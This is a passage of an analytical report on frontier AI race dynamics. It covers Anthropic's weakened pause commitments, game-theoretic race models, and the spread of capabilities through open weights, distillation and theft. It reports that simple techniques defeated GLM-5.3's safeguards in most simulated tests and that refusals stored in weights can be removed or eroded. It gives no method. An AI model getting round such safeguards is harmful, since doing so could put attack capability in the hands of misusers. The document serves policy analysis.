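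A pause can also help when nobody follows, if the company that pauses is ahead. Suppose Anthropic leads by three months. If it stops for six weeks, the world gets six extra weeks before anyone reaches the next level of capability. If it stops for a year, its rivals catch up after three months, and the remaining nine months add no further delay. The new policy covers this case by requiring Anthropic to delay when it clearly leads. But Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the clear evidence of a lead that the policy requires.

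Anthropic's delay is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's remark that stopping alone would help nobody. Better security for a model's weights makes theft less likely even if rivals don't pause. The commercial cost may also be smaller than companies fear. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, and a six-week delay costs much less than a year-long one. Still, the delay shows that a company can delay a release on its own for a limited time and a specific purpose.

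Every developer can truthfully use the part of Anthropic's argument about rivals to justify continuing. The part about safety benefits should be harder to use, because a company that publishes no safety research and lobbies against regulation cannot honestly say that the world needs it at the frontier. But companies judge their own merits, and all four developers in the example could believe that they were the most careful, even though at least three would be wrong.

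Anthropic also has a large financial interest in the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. That interest is a good reason for outsiders to check the argument's premises, though it doesn't make the argument false.

### Defenders and critics

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0 and defended it when it came out. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the policy.

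The policy's history gives his point about distortion some support. Anthropic found, for example, that having to test models every three months pushed its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. But Anthropic could have fixed such rules without giving up its promise to pause. It could have promised to stop unless it could make a strong argument for safety, which it now recommends to the whole industry. Detailed rules also make lapses easier to see. In 2024 Anthropic could report that it had finished one set of tests three days late, whereas it would be much harder to show that a company had failed to make "a significant effort".

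GovAI's assessment of version 3.0 was mixed. Anthropic now discloses more about risk and allows more outside review, but it has given up its firmest promise about what it would do if the risk were too high. Disclosure could make up for some of that loss if governments or the public acted on the information, but Anthropic cannot ensure that they will.

The AI Safety Index's reviewers were more critical, and blamed Anthropic and three competitors for damage to safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's role was arguably the most harmful, because campaigners and legislators had been able to cite its commitment to pause as proof that a leading company could make such a commitment.

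In November, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that it warns could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories range from Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, to Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster development.

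It is unfair to say that Anthropic made the February change "quietly", because it published the new policy, explained its reasons and kept the old versions online. The word better describes November's threshold announcement, which Anthropic made in a long legal filing. Zinner found no separate notice of it on the company's news or policy pages.

Another problem is that the statement concerns only one of several companies in the race. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single out Anthropic because it trades on a reputation for safety. If investors and engineers responded by moving to xAI or Meta, which both scored far lower on the index, total risk could easily rise. The signatories could answer that Anthropic's reputation makes the whole race look respectable, so damaging it would strengthen the case for rules that bind every company. It is unclear which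 effect would be larger.

### One policy, two possible grades

A grader can reasonably mark version 3.4 down as a broken promise. Anthropic told the public for more than two years that it would pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and customers, employees and legislators may have relied on that. The policy also no longer contains an equivalent of the unconditional promise Anthropic made in Seoul to hold back models that are too risky. Anthropic has not necessarily broken the Seoul promise, since it maintains that the risk from its models is low.

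Another grader could credit the same policy for candour. Anthropic has stated that one company cannot make the industry safe, committed to disclosing high absolute risk, and admitted that it might go ahead anyway. If a company kept an unconditional pledge that it privately expected to drop, its written policy would look stronger, but the company would be less honest.

Suppose a grader awards up to 10 points for firm commitments and up to 10 for honesty about total risk. Version 2.2 might get 9 for commitments and 3 for honesty, and version 3.4 might get 4 and 8. Both total 12, so the overall grade would not change even though Anthropic had dropped its main promise. If commitments counted twice as much as honesty, the score would fall from 21 out of 30 to 16. Whether Anthropic appeared to have become less responsible would depend on the weights.

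Max Tegmark, whose institute's index ranks Anthropic first, also signed the statement calling the company unsafe. These positions are consistent because the index compares Anthropic with its competitors and the statement does not. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same distinction in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still fall short of what the situation requires.

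Neither grader would have found out whether the new policy made a catastrophe more likely. That depends largely on whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers would slow down, carry on or speed up if Anthropic stopped.

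## A model of developers in a race

Nobody knows how OpenAI or Google DeepMind would react if Anthropic stopped, or how careful each company would be without competitors. Researchers have tried to reason about both questions with simplified models of a race. In the best known, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), how careful developers are depends largely on the conditions of the race, whatever their character.

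### The rules

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability, c, between 0 and a maximum called µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c - s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 - s and otherwise works as intended. Losing teams never finish their AI, so only the winner can cause a disaster.

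A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 - e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill counts compared with caution. If µ is 1, the largest possible advantage in skill helps a team as much as dropping every precaution. If µ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by taking slightly more risk.

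Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

### Two teams that know nothing

In one case, two teams race with µ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, there are no disasters and each has a 50% chance of success. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9 and the other doesn't, the less safe team wins 59.5% of the time. Its AI works in nine out of ten of those cases, so its chance of success rises to 53.6%, and its rival has the same incentive to lower safety.

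Once both teams have lowered their level of care to 0.5, neither can do better by changing its own level. Each wins half the time and succeeds a quarter of the time. A team that went down to 0.4 would win more often but succeed only 23.8% of the time, and one that went back up to 0.6 would succeed 24.3% of the time. With both at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 50%, and each team is half as likely to succeed as when both were fully careful.

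The general formula comes from balancing a gain against a loss. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s times e. But the team was going to win one time in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss are equal when

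s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

### What makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. In the first case, a team takes more risk the weaker it is. When teams know everyone's capability, the leading team always wins, and it can take more precautions the further ahead it is. The table gives the risk of disaster calculated from their formulas.

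| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk falls when skill counts for more and when teams care less about losing. It usually rises with the number of teams, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill counts for a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

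The most surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't respond to being weak, and teams that know nothing about each other can't discover that they are nearly tied. But this result assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck to the model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). In their version for two states, a one-point lead might give a 73% or a 99% chance of winning, depending on how decisive small leads are. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. AI companies publish test results with every major model, so their race is closer to the public case. Nobody has measured how much a small lead improves a company's chance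 of winning, so we don't know whether this openness adds to the danger.

### One careful team

The equilibrium formula depends on the number of teams, their enmity and how much skill matters, but not on any team's character. If a careful company replaced a careless one and had the same payoffs, it would face the same temptation and choose the same safety level.

A company that chose complete safety whatever its rivals did would be different. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case, but the results can be derived from their payoffs. The next table shows them for teams that know nothing about capabilities, with µ and enmity both at 1, assuming the other teams know about the commitment and adjust to it.

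| Teams | Risk in equilibrium | Risk if one team is always fully safe | That team's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 12% | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 4% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 90% | 89% | practically zero |

In a race of five, the careful team has in effect dropped out, and the other four keep racing one another. With one fewer serious competitor, they raise their safety levels slightly, from 0.20 to 0.25. The average safety level of all five teams doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4, so a grader who averaged them would report a great improvement, but the risk falls by only five percentage points. The main change is in who wins, since the careful team's chance drops from one in five to about one in 5,000.

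With only two teams, the same commitment raises the rival's safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82, because the rival needs to undercut the careful team only slightly. The careful team also benefits, succeeding one time in three instead of the one in four it would manage in equilibrium. A company's character therefore matters a good deal when it has one serious rival, but very little when it has nine.

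The size of the leader's lead also matters. With public capabilities and enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.3, and one that is a full point ahead can maintain complete safety. But a lead doesn't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind gives up, but a hostile state that is only somewhat behind may gamble on using the technology now. The paper compares that state to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting a corner. If the state catches up, the risk falls.

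The pressure also weakens if precautions slow teams down only a little. In the 2013 model, halving how much each precaution slows a team has the same effect as doubling µ. It lowers the risk from 50% to zero for two teams that know nothing, and from 80% to 60% for five such teams. Research on safeguards that slow development less can therefore make companies more careful without changing what they want.

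A binding agreement would help even more, because it could hold every team to complete safety. Without enforcement, each team would still gain by cheating slightly, so proposals for a joint pause need someone to check compliance.

### Would rivals slow down too?

Economists have since built models in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), each added company shifts more of the industry's resources towards speed. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though they can then expect to lose more from the technology than they gain. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This might explain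 why some executives warn of disaster while spending billions to build the technology first.

The same model gives some hope to a company that slows down first. If it can convince competitors that it will move more cautiously, they should slow down as well.

Gan is less optimistic. In his main example, three labs each put half their computing power into making models more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three labs together, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. If one lab adopted that pace alone, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they devote to capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall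 to 57%.

One lab's restraint thus achieves about a quarter of what the common rule would. That partly supports Anthropic's argument that the danger is a collective action problem, but an 18-point fall in the chance of catastrophe would still be a very large benefit from one company's decision. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize for leading is large compared with what each company would be worth anyway, and by speeding up if the prize is small. His main example is exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

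Gan also applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories promise internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but they promise nothing about speed and the accord has no penalties. Suppose the accord led all three labs in the model to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%. They would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from their customers. The risk would fall substantially, from 75% to 54%, but most of it would remain even though every lab had improved its conduct. Under a common rule, the same safety spending would bring the risk down to 4%.

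### When safety research encourages risk

Safety research can also lead companies to take more risk. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes may drive faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old pace. But they speed up because each month of delay now prevents less danger, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he tries, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

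Stafford and colleagues find that the effect can be strong enough to make the world less safe. A state may hold back the most powerful version of a weapon because it is too likely to go wrong. If that version becomes modestly safer, the state may decide to use it, and the total risk may then be higher than before. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the risk again.

This may not happen often. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a closely related model, calls an outright increase in risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice" because it requires restrictive assumptions. A partial loss of safety research's benefit is more plausible. In the same model, safety research helps most reliably when companies are reckless, because they are already building the most powerful systems they can and have no extra risk to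 take.

A company can therefore deserve credit in its grade for publishing safety research, even though the research benefits the world less than it appears to. This smaller benefit would be a poor reason to stop the research, since most of the benefit remains in Gan's examples.

### Imitation and an experiment

The models so far assume that developers calculate their best move, while evolutionary models assume that they copy whatever has worked for others. In the version by Han, Santos and colleagues (2021), safe development costs more and takes longer, so risk-takers can reach the prize first and their methods may spread. The group is better off with safe development only if the danger is great enough. If the danger is small, punishing speed holds back useful technology. When nobody yet knows how large the danger is, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive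 Incentives* (2020) therefore recommends rewards, such as helping a careful developer move faster, over punishments. A scorecard that sent customers to careful companies would be a reward of this kind.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar game on people. They recruited 471 participants online and based their main analysis on 338 of them. Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, which the two split if they were tied.

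A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. This made small amounts of risk very tempting. In a nine-round race with the 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe just once against an opponent who never did would win the whole prize and have less than a 7% chance of then losing it.

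Neither of the main predictions the researchers registered in advance held up. People chose Unsafe about as often with a 90% maximum as with a 60% maximum, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. They did choose Unsafe more often with a 10% maximum, in a group the researchers added after seeing the first results.

Later, exploratory analysis produced more interesting findings. In one regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a round in which the opponent had chosen Unsafe. The effect in the paper's title is much less certain. Only one of the two most detailed regressions found a statistically significant link between falling behind and choosing Unsafe, and only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely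 to choose Unsafe.

The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group. An Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. The best-supported lesson is that carelessness may spread by imitation. If it spreads among companies too, a scorecard that exposes the first company to cut corners could be useful, but the others could also learn from it that they are falling behind.

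AI models are not yet a substitute for human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven models play the same game, some of them in races of up to five players. Models could recite the rules and still fail to keep track of the race, and changing the labels for the two choices could change how they played. Adding competitors had no consistent effect.

### How real companies differ

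Real companies can profit from being careful. Businesses don't want a model that leaks their data or deletes their files, and a reader's comment in LessWrong's *AI arms race* argues that a system has to be safe in some respects to work at all. But customers mostly pay for safety that protects them, and they have much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from making a weapon. Competition could therefore improve a company's record on everyday harms while weakening its protection against catastrophe, and an overall grade that averages the two might not change.

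Liability and regulation change the payoffs too. In the 2013 model with enmity at 1, a team that causes a disaster is no worse off than if it had lost the race. Adding a penalty as large as the prize, paid only by the team responsible, lowers the risk of disaster from 80% to 30% in a five-team race where no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A company could not pay for a real catastrophe, so fines for careless testing are a more practical way to get some of this effect. The race also puts pressure on governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

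The model also describes a single race, whereas real companies race repeatedly and can build a reputation or stop cooperating with a competitor that cheats. Repetition only helps if they expect the race to continue. A company that believes the next AI model will decide everything has little reason to protect its reputation. In reality, the losers also release their AI models. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous the more the loser's carelessness contributes to the risk.

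There is little direct evidence from AI companies, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made testing more efficient. Both accounts could be true, and the number of days is a poor measure of how thorough the tests were. Several companies have weakened earlier pledges to pause, citing their rivals, and this fits the race models better. But a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons could also use competition as an excuse.

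Some evidence suggests that the race has not driven care down to its lowest level. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The race was already intense then, and it was more intense still at the time of Anthropic's delay in November 2026. These cases are compatible with a race in which companies take more care than they have to, but less than they would without rivals.

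A better test would compare how long each company spends on safety testing when a rival is about to release a model with how long it spends when no rival is. Companies have the dates and staff hours, and graders could ask for them.

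## Open-weight release and the spread of capabilities

In the 2013 race model, the losing teams never finish their AI. In practice, developers that come second usually reach the winner's level a few months later, and some of them then publish their model's weights. After that, the winner's safeguards stop only the people who still use the winner's model. A dangerous capability can therefore reach anyone who wants it, even if the company that first developed it met every standard a grader could set.

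### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer can monitor use, filter requests and ban users only while the model runs on the developer's own computers, so these safeguards don't apply once someone downloads the model's weights and runs them elsewhere. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them. One skilled person can remove a model's refusals and share the altered copy with thousands of people who could not have done it themselves.

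Safeguards can also weaken by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write, warns that further training on harmless data can erode a model's refusals. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

Waiting to release a closed model's weights delays the benefits but keeps the choice open, because a developer cannot take the weights back after publishing them. For the same reason, the framework advises open-weight developers to act on warning signs at a lower level of capability than closed developers do.

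### How far behind open models are

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model of similar capability. During this lag, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can run equally capable models unmonitored.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technically trained person with little security experience, and eight called for an expert with at least ten years of experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, so it was four months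 behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open models it had tested from January to September 2025.

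That narrowing is less certain than it looks from the figures. AISI has only a few simulated networks and treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks. The networks have no active defenders. A model that stalls halfway through one may lack hacking skill, or it may just be bad at following a long plan. On the other hand, AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The results cover only hacking, and AISI cautioned that they don't predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

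Other estimates of the lag differ. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), agreed that the model was about four months behind on hacking but put it six months behind overall. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general capability has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, gives a longer lag for hacking, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

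*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

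| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December | 93 days |

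The last two rows describe the same model. Until a better open model arrives, the lag grows by a day every day, so measuring it on release day gives the smallest figure. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, in which case the shorter figures overstate what open models can do.

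It is also unclear whether the lag is steadily shrinking. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trails Kimi by about three months. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban that did not reach Chinese developers would have left the strongest open model available.

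All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Companies often have stronger models in-house for some time before releasing them, so open-weight models are further behind the true frontier than the estimates indicate. But the extra time helps outside defenders little unless the company gives them early access.

### How capabilities get past a careful developer

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's account of what happened next. Within five months, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which, like Mythos Preview, could build complete cyberattacks by itself. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards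 between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past those on Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in making open models look dangerous. But CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and AISI reported that safeguards had barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. Anthropic's release was about as careful as a grader could have asked for. The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic its highest grade that summer and Z.ai a D-, but neither grade measured how soon Z.ai would catch up.

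The simplest way to catch up is to do the same research. Models tend to get better at hacking as they get better at programming, a skill every developer wants them to have. Moonshot found that its model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, and traced this to security material mixed in with the general training data and exercises.

Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard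 technique during talks in July. It is indeed common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A company can look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but it can't stop distillation altogether while it sells answers to the public.

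Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. Good security makes theft less likely, and a company that protects its weights poorly deserves a bad grade. But even the company with the best security could lose its weights to a determined intelligence service.

Falling costs then let more people use the capabilities that have spread. At advertised prices, AISI's long network attack cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, so that comparison overstates its cost advantage. But on short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Running the largest open models on one's own equipment still takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, so most hobbyists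 and small criminal groups couldn't run it without renting.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) combines all these routes into a single rate. If each route would independently give an adversary an adequate model at some average rate per year, the rates can be added together. Commey's illustrative total for well-resourced adversaries is 0.95 a year, which means an average wait of about a year and three weeks.

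Suppose, using invented figures, that rivals' own research contributes 0.40 of that total, distillation 0.30, access bought through intermediaries 0.15 and theft 0.10. If the leading developer made theft impossible, the total would fall to 0.85 and the average wait would grow by about six weeks. If it also stopped distillation, the total would fall to 0.55 and the average wait would be about nine months longer than with neither measure. A careful developer can therefore delay rivals considerably, but even perfect security would not slow their own research.

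### A careful release by Moonshot

Open-weight developers can take precautions too. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training while keeping ordinary programming. It added that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

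Moonshot also measured the effect of the removal, which few developers have done. On its own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version of the model with the material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the removal took away about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The rest apparently came with the model's better general abilities, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

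DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash had scored 85.7% on the same test, so by that measure K3.1 Pro was not the best free tool for hackers. But it became the most capable open-weight model overall. Broad skills such as planning and programming are useful in many kinds of attack, as well as in much honest work, so the release increased what anyone can do without supervision. This was true even though Moonshot had taken a precaution that lowered the model's performance and had published the results.

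Moonshot justified the release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). As a general rule, this would put no limit on how dangerous open models could become. Each time a closed developer released a better hacking model, the rule would allow an equally good open one three months later, even if open models never extended the frontier themselves.

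### When one optimist is enough

Suppose ten developers have equally capable models, and publishing any one of them would do more harm than good. All ten mean well and test carefully, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 - 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the decision in effect belongs to whoever is most optimistic about it. The more people there are, the more likely the most optimistic one is to be badly wrong, even if nobody is reckless or malicious.

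If one of the ten developers never made a mistake, the chance of a harmful release would fall only from 40% to 37%. If all ten halved their error rate, it would fall to 22%. Requiring a second developer to independently agree before any release would reduce it to about 9%, the chance that two or more of the ten are wrong. The 2016 paper similarly recommends that people in such a position pool their evidence, treat the others' restraint as a warning, or defer to a decision by the whole group.

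However, OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to closed models, so their decision not to publish weights is weak evidence that publishing would be dangerous. The 40% figure also assumes that developers' errors are independent. If every developer relied on the same misleading test, the chance of a release would be closer to 5%.

Giving every developer a veto creates the opposite danger, that a beneficial release is blocked. If each of ten developers independently had a 5% chance of objecting needlessly, at least one would block the release about 40% of the time. A rule requiring agreement should therefore not require unanimity, and it makes most sense for the few models where wrongly publishing would be much worse than wrongly waiting.

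### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey points out that withholding a model delays only people who can't get an equally good one some other way. A government agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal a model, distil one or find a foreign equivalent, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software often can't. Withholding could then delay the defender longer than the attacker, so it may not be the safe choice that the argument so far has assumed.

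In Commey's model, well-resourced adversaries find a substitute for the withheld weights at rate s and defenders at rate d. The chance that adversaries have found one by time t is 1 - exp(-st), and the formula for defenders uses d instead of s. Over time, withholding gives adversaries an advantage exactly when s is greater than d. With his illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year. Publishing the weights on the first day would raise both figures to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

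Commey notes that this doesn't show that publishing is better. Commey's model includes a third group, opportunists, who would misuse a powerful AI model if they could download it but would never steal or distil one. Withholding the weights stops nearly all of them, while publishing gives them nearly the full benefit. Much of the disagreement about open weights is about how many such people there are and how much harm one of them could do. In hacking, defenders may well gain more than opportunists, because they can use the same model to repair their software. Publishing a model that helped a novice make a biological weapon would be harder to justify, because a single success could kill a great many people and vaccines take much longer to produce than software patches.

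A compromise is to give selected defenders a head start and publish later, as Anthropic did in part with Mythos Preview. The head start is useful only if defenders finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders deploy at rate m and the window lasts for time t, the chance of this is

m/(m + s) × (1 - exp(-(m + s)t)).

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if they had unlimited time. The second is the chance that either side finishes within the window. If defenders need six months on average (m = 2), s is 0.95 and the window is six months, the result is 52%. The table gives results for other speeds and windows, with s still at 0.95.

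| Average time defenders need | 3-month window | 6-month window | 1-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 32% | 44% | 51% |
| 6 months | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 3 months | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |

Faster patching can be worth more than a longer delay. Defenders who need three months to patch and have a six-month window do better than defenders who need six months and have no time limit. But the speed of patching depends on software companies, hospitals, power companies and millions of ordinary users, and an AI company's grade doesn't cover any of them.

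Z.ai has tried a short version of this approach. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. At the rates in the middle row, a two-week window gives defenders about a 7% chance of finishing first. Two weeks may be enough to find out what a model can do, but it is far too short to repair the software that the model can attack.

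Attackers can exploit a flaw even after defenders have written a fix, if users haven't received it yet. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the days between Mozilla publishing a fix for Firefox and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to work out how to attack six recent versions of Firefox, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per attack. Getting fixes to users sooner would help protect them against every model, open or closed.

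Commey also compares four complete policies: permanent control, a head start followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with almost no safeguards. Publication with safeguards came out best in 44% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, the head start in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and publication with almost no safeguards in 7%. In the model, safeguards help even though experts can remove them, because they still deter some opportunists.

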